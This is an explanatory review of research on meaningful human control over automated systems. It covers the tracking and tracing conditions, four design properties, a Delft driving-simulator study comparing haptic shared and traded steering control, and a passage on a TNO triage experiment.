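# Measuring Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems: Linking Operators' Perceptions to Objective Metrics

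## What is meaningful human control, and what would it mean to measure it?

Most driving automation on sale today keeps the car in its lane, holds its speed and brakes for the traffic ahead. The driver watches the road and takes over when the car gets something wrong, and is still legally responsible if the takeover comes too late. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a tension, since the driver keeps the legal responsibility while doing much less of the driving.

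Meaningful human control (MHC) means that an automated system responds to the reasons of the relevant humans and that responsibility for its behaviour can be traced to at least one of them. The idea comes from arms-control diplomacy and moral philosophy, and for years the debate about it was mostly theoretical. A few researchers have since begun to test it experimentally. They put an operator and a machine in a situation where the two may disagree, record what happens, ask the operator how much control and responsibility they felt, and examine how the answers relate to the records. This procedure may measure MHC or only something related to it, depending on what exactly MHC is.

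### From autonomous weapons to tracking and tracing

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that such weapons would fail to distinguish combatants from civilians, and that nobody would be held accountable for the war crimes they committed. Some also argued that it is wrong to let a machine make life-and-death decisions, however well it performs. From 2013 onwards, the campaign group Article 36 combined these concerns into a demand that humans keep meaningful control over the use of force, and with it the moral responsibility. Many states and scholars agreed, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what such control meant, and so could not derive regulations or designs from it.

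They began by arguing that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control, because a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but controls almost nothing that matters. Making a causal difference may also not be enough if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not understand what the machine can and cannot do.

The demand for meaningful human control responds to the responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, arguing that if neither the maker nor the user can predict what the machine will do, it is hard to blame either fairly. Later writers distinguished several gaps, and Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated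 vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, adopt a division into four. In the first, nobody can fairly be blamed. In the others, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency, people can no longer make sense of their own conduct to one another, or designers or users are too little aware of their obligations or too little motivated to meet them. The Level 2 driver is an awkward case. The law and the manufacturer name the driver as responsible, so there is no gap on paper, but the driver may have been unable to prevent the crash. Calvert and his co-authors warn that such nominal responsibility may be unreasonable on psychological or moral grounds.

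Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of meaningful human control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia may see why they should go out and help a stranger but still fail to go, because the mechanism behind their behavior doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

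The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans. "Respond" has a precise sense here, borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a military system has to establish whether children are present at a target. It tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report any if they were not. The system's behaviour must track human reasons in the same way, so that if the commander's moral reasons changed, the behaviour would change with them. Tracking need not be perfect, and in practice someone has to set a threshold for how reliable it must be.

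Their clearest example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs in its training set had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The example matters for measurement because tracking depends on what a system would do in other situations. A recording of one uneventful drive in which the car did everything the driver wanted cannot show whether the car tracks the driver's reasons or follows a fixed path that happened to match them. To tell the two apart, somebody has to create a situation in which the human's reasons and the machine's programme call for different actions.

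The tracing condition requires that responsibility for the system's behaviour trace back to at least one human who understands the system and their own role. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but we still hold them responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving several people and a machine. An airline pilot normally defers to the collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but can override it. The pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow the right action when it is needed. If the pilot skipped the check, responsibility for a collision traces to that omission. If the pilot did everything properly but an engineer or inspector did not, it traces to the engineer or inspector.

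The definition requires only that the reasons be *human* reasons, so a system can sometimes ignore its operator and still be under MHC, provided it follows the relevant reasons of a designer or legislator. A system can also be under MHC while serving bad ends, because the concept concerns who controls the system and who is responsible for it, not whether its goal is good.

### Four properties an engineer could work with

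Tracking and tracing are still too abstract to build or test. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022), written by a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, turns them into four properties of a system made up of humans and AI. It uses two cases, a car that can complete a whole trip alone but needs constant supervision, and a hiring tool that scores applicants' recorded video interviews. The tool bases its scores on facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and passes on everyone above a threshold that the employer sets.

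The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay inside it. Car makers already specify an operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and traffic they designed the automation for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral circumstances, so that the domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. They note that common sense is enough to tell us not to use a hammer as a weapon. Common sense is less adequate for a complex AI system, so someone has to write the boundary down. For the car, the relevant reasons might include avoiding accidents, saving time and keeping older people mobile, and these can conflict. They expect the boundary to stay blurred, so they want humans to decide when the system may cross it.

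The human and the AI agent have *shared representations* when their pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities are compatible. In the car, it is dangerous if the driver believes the car is in charge while its software assigns control to the driver. In hiring, the employer, the applicant and the scoring model may use different definitions of words like "teamwork" or "creativity".

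Meaningful human control also requires *sufficient ability and authority to control*. The group adopts an ordering from earlier work on human–machine systems, in which a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver who may take the wheel at any time has full authority. But that authority is worth little if the driver can't use it, either because the car sounds its alarm only in the last second or because months of passive supervision have dulled the driver's skills. A manager's final say over every hire is likewise worth little if the manager simply signs whatever list the software produces. People who are held responsible without having authority and ability serve as scapegoats.

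Finally, the *actions of the AI agents must link to humans who are aware of their moral responsibility*. The forward link requires that anyone making a morally weighty decision, in design or in use, knows at that moment that they will answer for it, and the backward link requires that an investigator can readily find the human decisions that led to an outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this is stricter than the original tracing condition, but they want it because a responsibility gap remains if someone is responsible in principle but nobody can identify them afterwards.

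They regard all four properties as necessary but do not claim that the four are sufficient together. Each property comes in degrees, and more of any one should improve tracking or tracing. They leave the question of how much is enough in a given setting to case-by-case judgement. Suryana (2026) similarly states, in a proposition attached to the Delft University of Technology doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control. An experiment might therefore show that one design gives its users more control than another in some respect, but there is no pass mark to test a design against.

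Operators can also assess some of these properties better than others. Drivers can report whether they felt able to steer or whether the car seemed to understand them, but they cannot see whether the manufacturer kept proper records of its design decisions.

Calvert (2025) addresses this last difficulty in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. He argues that different fields had produced so many versions of MHC that the concept was losing a shared meaning. He reviewed work in defence, automated driving and healthcare, derived common principles, and proposed a framework for any autonomous system. The framework divides a system into components and assigns to each the people and processes that influence it, ordered by how close they are to the machine. Control is *proximal* when it is close to the action, as when a driver steers away from a cyclist,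 and *distal* when it is further away, as with a designer's choices, a regulator's rules or a society's norms. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for autonomous weapons because the operator is the only human in it.

This work mainly builds on the four properties by identifying where to look for control. It is conceptual and draws on the literature. Calvert does describe one attempt to quantify control, a "cascade" model for automated driving that he and others published in 2024. The model rates how far each human connected with the vehicle can exert meaningful control and produces a score. The score is based on an analysis of the system's components and does not measure how a particular driver behaves, or what that driver believes, when the car heads for a motorcycle.

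### Why neither answers nor logs are enough

A researcher can collect two kinds of data to measure meaningful human control. *Subjective perception* is what operators report about their own experience, such as whether they felt in control, understood, or responsible. An *objective metric* is a quantity the researcher computes from recorded behaviour or outcomes without asking for the operator's opinion, such as how many seconds after the car swerves the driver first applies counter-pressure to the wheel.

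People can be wrong about how much control they have. George and colleagues acknowledge that drivers answering their questionnaire may report feeling in control even when they have little actual ability or authority to change the outcome. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Calvert and colleagues, faulty sensors fed a new automatic control system that the pilots did not understand and did not know was installed. If those pilots had rated their feeling of control a week earlier, they would probably have given high ratings in good faith, because they did not know about the system.

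Logs have the opposite weakness, since they record what a driver did but not what the driver understood. Suppose two drivers each seize the wheel 0.8 seconds after the car turns towards a motorcyclist. One knows that the system sometimes misses motorcycles and has accepted the job of catching those misses, while the other is simply startled. The two recordings may be identical, but only the first driver has the understanding that tracing requires. After several years of work on both kinds of data, Suryana also concludes that driving data can capture aspects of tracking in concrete events, but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

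An objective measurement may be beyond dispute, but its connection to control is still a hypothesis. In George and colleagues' simulator, faster reactions went with lower ratings of control from the drivers themselves, contrary to the researchers' natural assumption that a driver who reacts faster has more control. Collecting both kinds of data reveals this disagreement but does not settle which kind to believe.

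### What crash analyses and interviews could establish

Before anyone ran such experiments, researchers evaluated MHC in driving in two main ways. One was to work backwards from accidents. In a fatal crash in 2016, for instance, a car in autonomous mode failed to recognise a large white truck and misclassified it as part of the sky. Calvert and colleagues conclude from analyses of such crashes that operational control, the ability to steer and brake, can exist without meaningful control. Some of the crashes happened in conditions the automation was not designed for. In many, the driver was expected to step in and could not.

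The timing alone makes this plausible. In one cited study, drivers needed anywhere from 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated vehicle. A manufacturer that relies on the driver as the last safeguard is assuming a response near the fast end of that range. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and about 720 metres in 26.

Crash analysis is limited as evidence about MHC in general because it samples only failures. It excludes the drives in which a person noticed an error and corrected it, so it cannot show how often control works or which design helps. George and colleagues add that such analyses miss the moment-to-moment interaction between driver and car. Crash analyses also provide little evidence of what drivers generally think their role is.

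Interviews address that question directly. The largest study of this kind, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), draws on 103 semi-structured interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or its more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) had used Tesla interviews to compare tracking with drivers' sense of safety and their trust; the 2025 study also covers tracing. The interviewers recruited participants through Tesla groups on social media and referrals, and spoke to them over Zoom for 78 minutes on average. Participants worked through a prepared list of questions largely on their own, to limit the interviewer's influence. They described when they had felt unsafe, how their trust had changed and how they typically used the system.

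The analysts assessed the transcripts against criteria for the two conditions. They interpreted "reasons" as *expectations*. For example, if a driver expects the car to obey the traffic rules, the car tracks that reason when it obeys them. Tracking failed when the technology reached its limits, and in bad weather or on poor infrastructure. It was also weaker when the car's technical performance and the user's satisfaction did not match. Tracing varied with how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were, and which of the two Tesla systems they were using.

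That is a much richer picture than a crash file gives, and it comes from ordinary driving. But the interviewers had collected the material for other purposes. They didn't introduce participants to MHC or ask questions designed to measure it, so the analysts had to infer it from remarks about safety, trust and responsibility. George and colleagues accept that the result shows only partial alignment with MHC. The sample leans towards enthusiasts because it drew on online Tesla groups, and Tesla selected the Beta users partly by their safety scores. Most importantly, the study did not compare the interviews with recordings of the drives, so it could not check a participant's claim that they always stayed ready to intervene.

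Researchers can thus use crash analysis to study what happened and the interviews to study drivers' states of mind, but neither method gives them good evidence of both. The main argument for running an experiment is that it can measure both in the same person within minutes of the same event.

### Whose control?

The experiments focus on drivers because it is much easier to put a driver in a simulator and ask how it felt than to do the same with the committee that approved the car. George and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the driver, and they name others who share control: policy-makers who write traffic rules, agencies that certify vehicles, and companies that design the automation. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) also treats the problem as one of deployment and regulation.

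An operator's low scores therefore do not prove that a system lacks MHC, because its behaviour may still follow the relevant reasons of someone further up the chain, who may properly bear responsibility. An automatic brake that overrules a distracted driver could be such a case. High scores, even from many drivers, do not make up for a maker's omissions either. For example, a driver may feel fully in charge of a car whose maker never decided, or never wrote down, what it should do around motorcycles.

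## What did the driving-simulator experiment do, and what did it find?

Between December 2023 and April 2024, 24 people drove a simulated car that steered towards a motorcyclist once in every automated drive. George and colleagues wanted to know how far two ways of dividing the steering between driver and automation let drivers experience meaningful human control, and whether anything in the recorded driving corresponded to that experience. They present the results as preliminary evidence for an evaluation method and warn against treating them as general findings about people and automation.

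### The road, the car and the failure

The participants were 13 men and 11 women, aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community of Delft University of Technology. Many had little experience with automated vehicles. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and noise-cancelling headphones and repeatedly drove the same 1.4 kilometres of two-lane country road, using a steering wheel that could push back against their hands.

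The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and the participants had no pedals, so they could act on any disagreement with the automation only by steering. Nine vehicles ahead were travelling in the same direction at 40 km/h, and five came the other way, so the participants repeatedly had to move into the opposite lane to overtake. Because the car was only 10 km/h faster than the vehicles it was passing, it faced oncoming traffic for several seconds at a time. The researchers spaced the traffic so that a driver who steered well could pass every vehicle safely.

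The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. In every automated drive, that path led into the side of one of two motorcycles, as if the car's sensors had missed it. The car hit the motorcycle unless the driver intervened. An automation error like this, which comes without any warning to the operator, is a *silent failure*.

The researchers varied the position of the target motorcycle from drive to drive so that participants could not learn where the danger would be, but participants still had reason to expect one. The researchers had told them that the system was still in development, might detect objects wrongly, and needed their intervention when it behaved unsafely. Every automated drive also contained a failure, so anyone paying attention could have expected another by the third or fourth. The reaction times therefore come from forewarned drivers and are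 probably a poor guide to how quickly someone would react in the second hour of an uneventful motorway trip.

Participants experienced the failure under two control modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel where the automation is heading and follow or resist it. In *traded control*, the driver takes over the steering entirely by intervening. In the experiment, this happened when the driver's turning force on the wheel, or torque, exceeded 0.2 newton metres, roughly the effect of hanging 100 grams from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. Once the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back.

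Engineers disagree about whether traded or shared control is better for driving, and this experiment was not designed to decide between them. George and colleagues deliberately built basic versions that would feel different from each other. Their traded control gave no sound before a handover and never asked the driver to take over, and their shared control did not adapt its path to the driver. A commercial system of either kind might do better.

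Each participant first completed four practice drives. They then completed one manual drive and eight automated drives, four in each mode, in an order randomised for each participant. A drive lasted about 103 seconds, and the whole session lasted 90 minutes. After every automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of the statements represent three of the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed.

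| Statement, in short | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the car | Sufficient ability and authority to control |
| The car understood my intentions | Shared representations |
| I understood the car's behaviour | Shared representations |
| The car and I were working towards the same goal | Shared representations |
| I felt responsible for the driving task | Actions linked to a responsible human |
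| I felt safe | Perceived safety (not one of the four properties) |
| I trusted the car | Trust (not one of the four properties) |

No statement covers the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes. The researchers added safety and trust because earlier work suggested that both strongly influence how drivers judge their control over an automated car. After the manual drive, participants rated only control, responsibility and safety.

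### What the researchers computed from the recordings

The researchers computed nine metrics for each drive. Two of them concern only the failure. *Reaction time* is the time between the automation starting to steer sharply towards the motorcyclist and the driver's first detectable response. *Minimum time to collision* measures how close the encounter came to a crash, as the fewest seconds left before impact if both vehicles carried on as they were.

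The remaining metrics cover the whole drive. *Maximum steering torque* is the strongest force the driver applied to the wheel, a sign of effort. *Steering reversal rate*, another measure of effort, is how many times per second the driver reversed the wheel by more than one degree. *Jerk* measures how abruptly the car's acceleration changed, although participants could not feel this because the simulator did not move. The *number of takeovers* is how often the driver overrode the automation or began to push against it. *Trajectory deviation* is the typical distance between the car's path and the path stored in the automation. *Overtaking time* is the total time spent in the opposite lane.

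The ninth metric, *torque conflict*, produced the study's only confirmed link between perception and behaviour. Suryana, one of the two lead authors, gives the formula in his dissertation, which contains another version of the same experiment:

$$C(t) = -\,\tau_H(t)\cdot\tau_A(t)$$

Here τ_H is the driver's torque and τ_A the automation's at a given moment, positive in one direction and negative in the other. If left is positive and the driver pushes left with 1.5 newton metres while the automation pushes right with 1.0, the product is −1.5, which the minus sign turns into a conflict of 1.5. If both push left with the same torques, the result is −1.5, which indicates agreement. Torques below 0.2 newton metres are left out of the calculation, so a driver who resists with 0.1 registers no conflict however hard the automation pushes.

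The formula multiplies the two torques, so the score depends on both and not only on the driver's effort. A driver who pushes with 1.5 against 1.0 gets the same score as one who pushes with 3.0 against 0.5. Averaging over the drive removes more detail. Two seconds at a conflict of 1.5 add as much to the average as ten seconds at 0.3, although a short, fierce struggle near a motorcycle probably feels different from a mild tug along a straight road.

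Before turning to the results, George and colleagues predicted how each metric would differ between the modes, except overtaking time, which they thought personal preference could raise or lower. They also made 15 predictions about how the ratings would relate to the metrics. They expected drivers to feel more in control after drives with quick reactions, low maximum torque, few steering reversals, little jerk and a long time to collision. They expected conflict and takeovers to lower the feeling of being understood, and conflict and steering reversals to lower the driver's own understanding of the car. They expected conflict, maximum torque, steering reversals and takeovers to weaken the sense of working together. They expected drivers to feel more responsible after many takeovers and large deviations from the stored path, because in those drives the driver had done more to decide where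 the car went.

### How the two modes differed

Each participant drove eight times, and some people steer harder than others on every drive, so one person's drives are not independent observations. The researchers therefore used a *linear mixed-effects model*, a regression for repeated measurements that gives each participant their own baseline. They expressed each metric in standard deviations so that metrics measured in seconds and in newton metres could be compared. A difference of 1 between modes is a difference of one standard deviation.

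| Metric | Prediction for shared control | Traded minus shared control | p-value | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Maximum steering torque | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | −1.37 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Minimum time to collision | Longer | −0.35 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Torque conflict | Lower | −0.10 | 0.42 | No |
| Steering reversal rate | Lower | 0.00 | 0.99 | No |
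| Jerk | Lower | −0.10 | 0.36 | No |
| Trajectory deviation | Higher | −0.10 | 0.48 | No |

Four of the eight predictions held. Under haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, intervened more often, needed less force and kept further from a collision. The collision result is the least certain of the four. In his dissertation, Suryana corrects for the number of tests and does not count this result as confirmed.

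George and colleagues suggest that shared control keeps drivers more engaged and readier to act. That may be right, but the two largest differences in the table could come partly from how they defined the metrics, because the definitions differed between modes. The driver's reaction began when torque conflict first appeared under shared control, but when the automation's authority fell below a set level under traded control. Each new push against the automation counted as a takeover under shared control, so a driver could make several in quick succession. Under traded control, the automation had to regain authority before the driver could take it away again, and it only started to do so after a second of light steering. Maximum torque and time to collision avoid this problem because the researchers calculated them the same way for both modes.

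The safety result also agrees with an earlier simulator experiment on traffic flow, *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022). When the automation failed silently, drivers under full automation came closer to the vehicle ahead than drivers under haptic shared control. This supports the safety result only indirectly, because full automation is not the same as traded control. The earlier experiment is also another case in which a difference in safety did not show up clearly in what drivers reported, since their ratings gave no clear evidence that they found either system more useful (p = 0.054) or more satisfying (p = 0.965).

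### Conflict and the feeling of being understood

The data confirmed one of the 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour. The more torque conflict there was in a drive, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Suryana's plots show the ratings on their original ten-point scale, so the slope appears to mean that one standard deviation more conflict went with a rating about a third of a point lower. The effect is modest but makes sense, because a wheel that pushes against the driver's steering gives the driver reason to think the car has not understood where they want to go.

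However, the car followed its stored path with fixed settings and could not detect or adapt to what the driver wanted. A driver who happened to prefer a similar path through the traffic would meet little resistance and might feel understood, while one who preferred to stay out longer before returning to the lane would have to fight the wheel. George and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that designers may be able to produce a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning the controller carefully, without making the car more intelligent or adaptive.

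Tracking requires the car to respond to the driver's reasons. In this experiment, the automation's plan would have been the same whatever those reasons were, yet drivers could still give high ratings for being understood. The rating measures how well the car's behaviour happened to match the driver's expectations, which is a problem for using it as evidence of meaningful human control.

### Slower reactions, more felt control

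In the only other statistically significant link, slower reactions unexpectedly went with higher ratings of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). On the ten-point scale, ratings would rise by about a quarter of a point for each standard deviation increase in reaction time.

Drivers gave haptic shared control higher ratings for control and also reacted faster when using it. George and colleagues argue that this counts against complacency, the first explanation they consider. Earlier studies of automated driving had found that drivers who feel firmly in control may relax and respond late. If complacency were the explanation here, reactions should have been slower in the mode that gave drivers the stronger feeling of control.

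This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a pattern that holds between two modes need not hold among the drives within one mode. A wheel that constantly transmits the automation's intended actions could make everyone react faster and feel more in control, while the most confident drivers in that mode still react later than the rest. Suryana's separate analyses are compatible with this. The slope is positive in both modes (0.16 under shared control and 0.19 under traded control), though neither value is significant. The comparison between modes also relies on the two different definitions of a reaction.

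George and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the size of the correction. A driver who reacts early needs only a small movement and may hardly notice making it. A driver who reacts late has to swerve away from the motorcycle, and may feel a stronger *sense of agency*, the experience of causing an action and its effects. Psychologists have found that people perceive their own actions as weaker than they are, which could make a small correction hard to notice. People also tend to judge the time between their action and its result as shorter than it was. The researchers did not test either effect, but suggest both for future work.

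The experiment's data give this explanation little support. If forceful corrections made people feel in control, ratings of control should have risen with maximum torque, but they did not (slope 0.04, p = 0.67). This does not rule out the explanation, because the maximum torque in a drive may have occurred somewhere other than at the motorcycle. A better test would measure the force of the correction during the failure and ask drivers about control immediately afterwards.

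None of the other 13 predicted links was statistically significant. Two came fairly close in the expected direction, with lower ratings of control after drives with more steering reversals (p = 0.086) and more jerk (p = 0.083). With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed weak relationships. George and colleagues also suspect that their metrics were too coarse, because drivers seem to judge particular moments while most of the metrics summarise the whole drive. If the car returns to its lane too early once but drives well for the other 95 seconds, the average may look fine even though the driver remembers the mistake.

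### Patterns to test again

The researchers also searched the data for links they had not predicted. They compared seven ratings with nine metrics, first across all automated drives and then for each mode separately. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, because at this stage they preferred false positives to missed links. Some significant results would be expected by chance alone, so the results below should be treated as material for new hypotheses.

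Drivers rated haptic shared control higher on most statements. In Suryana's figures, the advantage was 1.17 points for safety, 1.03 for control, 0.85 for understanding the car, 0.79 for working together and 0.68 for trust. Ratings did not differ significantly between the modes on whether the car understood the driver (p = 0.15) or whether the driver felt responsible (p = 0.21).

Under traded control, more torque conflict was strongly linked to feeling less understood (slope −0.44). Under shared control, that link was almost absent (−0.04), and more conflict went with a greater feeling of control (0.39, p = 0.01). Perhaps drivers who pushed against the wheel and got their way took that as proof that they were in charge. If this pattern holds in another sample, reducing conflict to make drivers feel understood could also make them feel less in control.

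Several other patterns concerned safety, trust and responsibility:

- Drivers felt less safe after drives with more jerk (−0.22, p = 0.01), even though they could not physically feel it.
- They trusted the car more when its path deviated further from the stored one (0.24, p = 0.01), but they also felt less in control (−0.19, p = 0.02).
- Longer overtaking time went with higher ratings of safety and trust. This may be specific to a road where staying out longer kept the car away from the vehicles it was passing.
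- Under traded control, drivers felt more responsible after drives in which they had applied a high maximum torque (0.24, p = 0.04), and less responsible after drives with much conflict (−0.27, p = 0.03).

One exploratory result is almost certainly printed with the wrong sign. George and colleagues describe a positive correlation under traded control between minimum time to collision and feeling understood, but print the slope as −0.253. Suryana prints +0.253 for the same relationship, and both versions discuss it as positive. The intended finding is that drivers felt better understood when the encounter with the motorcycle was less critical.

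### What drivers wrote afterwards

At the end of the session, participants answered 14 open questions, two for each of the seven statements. For example, one question asked for situations in which they had felt sufficiently in control, and the other for situations in which they had not. Two researchers sorted the answers into 47 factors and settled a fair number of initial disagreements by discussion. The paper cites only one to four participants for each point, so the answers show what can matter to a driver but not how often it does.

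In their comments on control, participants valued being able to override the car easily and having continuous access to the steering. They disliked forces that worked against their intention, which felt like having control taken away. Four described the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover. One mentioned not being able to change the speed. The lack of pedals may have lowered the ratings for both modes.

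The answers about understanding support the result on torque conflict. Participants felt understood when the car seemed to anticipate an overtaking manoeuvre or when the wheel gave way easily, and misunderstood when the car resisted them or returned to the lane too early. Some, however, found a gentle torque useful because it signalled what the car was about to do. An average of opposing torques cannot distinguish helpful torque from unwelcome torque unless drivers respond to them differently.

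Participants felt more responsible in dangerous situations and when they did not trust the car, and less responsible on straight, monotonous stretches or in light traffic. One felt less responsible after realising that the car could complete a manoeuvre without help. Too little involvement could also make participants feel less responsible, as when one let the wheel turn by itself under traded control. So could too much pressure, as when another felt forced into a movement under shared control.

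If danger makes drivers feel responsible, a safer and more reliable car may make them feel less responsible, which is a problem for designers. Suryana goes further in a proposition based on his Tesla studies, claiming that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The simulator answers also link danger to feeling responsible, but there are far too few of them to support the word "only". George and colleagues caution that making drivers intervene more often just to keep them feeling responsible could conflict with safety.

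Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues infer that telling drivers beforehand that they were responsible was enough for them to accept responsibility, even where the system's limitations may have kept them from fulfilling it. Every driver was told this, so the experiment cannot show that the instruction made the difference. If it did, that would be troubling, because a manufacturer could obtain high ratings of responsibility just by stating in the manual that drivers are responsible.

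The researchers derive three recommendations for partially automated cars from the ratings and answers. Drivers should be able to intervene without effort, the car should clearly signal its planned actions through touch, sight or sound, and it should always be obvious who has authority over what. The recommendations are sensible, but they draw more on the open answers and exploratory results than on the confirmed predictions.

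### A recipe for further experiments

George and colleagues regard the method as their main contribution and set it out in six steps that researchers could apply to other machines:

1. Find a scenario in which the reasons of the operator and the automation may conflict, because their beliefs, desires or intentions do not match. Here, the driver saw a motorcyclist that the car behaved as if it had missed.
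2. Decide which properties of meaningful human control matter in that scenario. They left out the moral operational design domain, which did not vary.
3. Derive the perceptions to ask about from those properties, both in ratings after each trial and in open questions at the end.
4. Choose objective metrics that suit the task, and state in advance how each should relate to the perceptions.
5. Run the experiment, collect the data and analyse them.
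6. If necessary, revise the metrics and questions in light of the open answers.

The fourth step is important because it committed the researchers to a direction. The result on reaction time therefore counts as a failed prediction, and the researchers could not present it as expected. The optional sixth step needs more care. If researchers choose a new metric because it fits what participants said, they need to test it on new participants. Otherwise, they will only confirm what they already know about the original ones.

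"Measuring Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems" suggests several uses for such experiments. Manufacturers could compare designs and include the results in the safety case for a new vehicle, regulators could ask for changes or more operator training, and licensing bodies could test how well drivers and remote operators work with automation. The paper adds that a licensing test would need automation that supports human control, since otherwise it would measure how well people cope with a bad design. These uses are not yet practical, because a regulator would need metrics with a known relationship to control, and most of the candidate metrics in this experiment did not show one.

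The researchers acknowledge other limits. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may have taken more risks and felt safer than they would on a road. A 90-minute session cannot show how people adapt over days of use. A single question per perception is a limited measure of a complex idea. The researchers also did not measure workload or how well drivers understood the surrounding traffic, although both affect a person's ability to control the car. The question about responsibility covered only drivers' awareness of it, not whether an investigator could later trace an outcome to the right person.

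The scenario also limits how the metrics can be interpreted. The car always handled the motorcycle wrongly, so intervening was the correct response in every automated drive. George and colleagues want future experiments to include cases in which the automation does better than the driver, such as emergency braking or a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. In those cases, a quick and forceful intervention could cause a crash, and a driver who held back might be exercising better control.

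## What have experiments on medical triage and firefighting shown?

A doctor with one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it has no single sensible option, unlike a driver heading for a motorcyclist, and the choice may depend on moral views as much as on medical facts. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch organisation for applied research, used choices like this to test measures of meaningful human control. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the decision-making people left to an AI agent and looked at which measures changed. A group from Delft and TNO has since done similar work with simulated firefighting robots.

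Both projects compare *team designs*, which are fixed divisions of tasks and decision authority between a human and an AI agent.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

The triage sessions took place in February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19 in the Netherlands. Hospitals feared "code black", the point at which they could no longer give every patient normal care, and the government had prepared a protocol for choosing between patients on non-medical grounds. The protocol was hotly debated in public, and the researchers assumed this would help participants take the task seriously.

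The 21 participants were 19 to 47 years old and had higher education but no medical background. Each played a physician who sent incoming patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. The hospital had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients, although participants knew only to expect between 12 and 20. Patients could deteriorate or die while they waited. A card showed each patient's symptoms, fitness, age, gender, marital status, profession and a short life story. Participants had to follow a simplified version of the Dutch triage guidelines as closely as they could, and to decide for themselves where the guidelines did not settle a case.

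They did this four times, with a new set of 16 patients each time:

- *Baseline.* The participant decided alone.
- *Advice.* The agent showed statistics on earlier patients and recommended a treatment, and the participant decided. The researchers warned that the advice might contain errors.
- *Divided.* The participant and the agent each handled some of the patients. The agent passed close calls to the participant, and alerted the participant when a shortage of beds forced it to give less care than its rule called for.
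- *Autonomous.* The agent decided on every patient, using a rule that the researchers had derived beforehand from the participant's answers to a short questionnaire. The participant could only watch.

Every participant did the baseline first and then the other three conditions in random order, so comparisons with the baseline mix the effect of the agent with the effect of practice.

In the divided and autonomous designs, the agent scored each patient. It gave 1, 2 or 3 points for mild, moderate or severe symptoms, and added or subtracted a combined total of up to one point for fitness, age, profession, gender and marital status. Patients with 3 or more points went to intensive care, those with at least 2 but less than 3 went to the ward, and the rest went home. If a participant had said that older patients, women, married people and care workers should have priority, a single male librarian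 of 28 with moderate symptoms and low fitness would score 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the agent would send him home. A married nurse of 62 in the same medical condition would score 2 + 0.6 = 2.6 and get a ward bed. If a participant had no preference about age or profession, the agent used the priorities in the guidelines.

### Subjective, normative and moral control

Van den Bosch and colleagues reason that the human leader of such a team wants it to do what the leader intends, obey the rules set by an outside authority, and act in line with the leader's own conscience. This gives three components of MHC. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) proposed an earlier version of all three in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*.

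*Subjective control* is the control the person experiences. After each round, participants rated four statements on a five-point scale. The researchers also showed them four randomly chosen decisions their team had made and asked how content they were with each.

*Normative control* is the ability to make the team comply with the guidelines. The researchers measured it as the share of the 16 decisions that a medical expert judged compliant.

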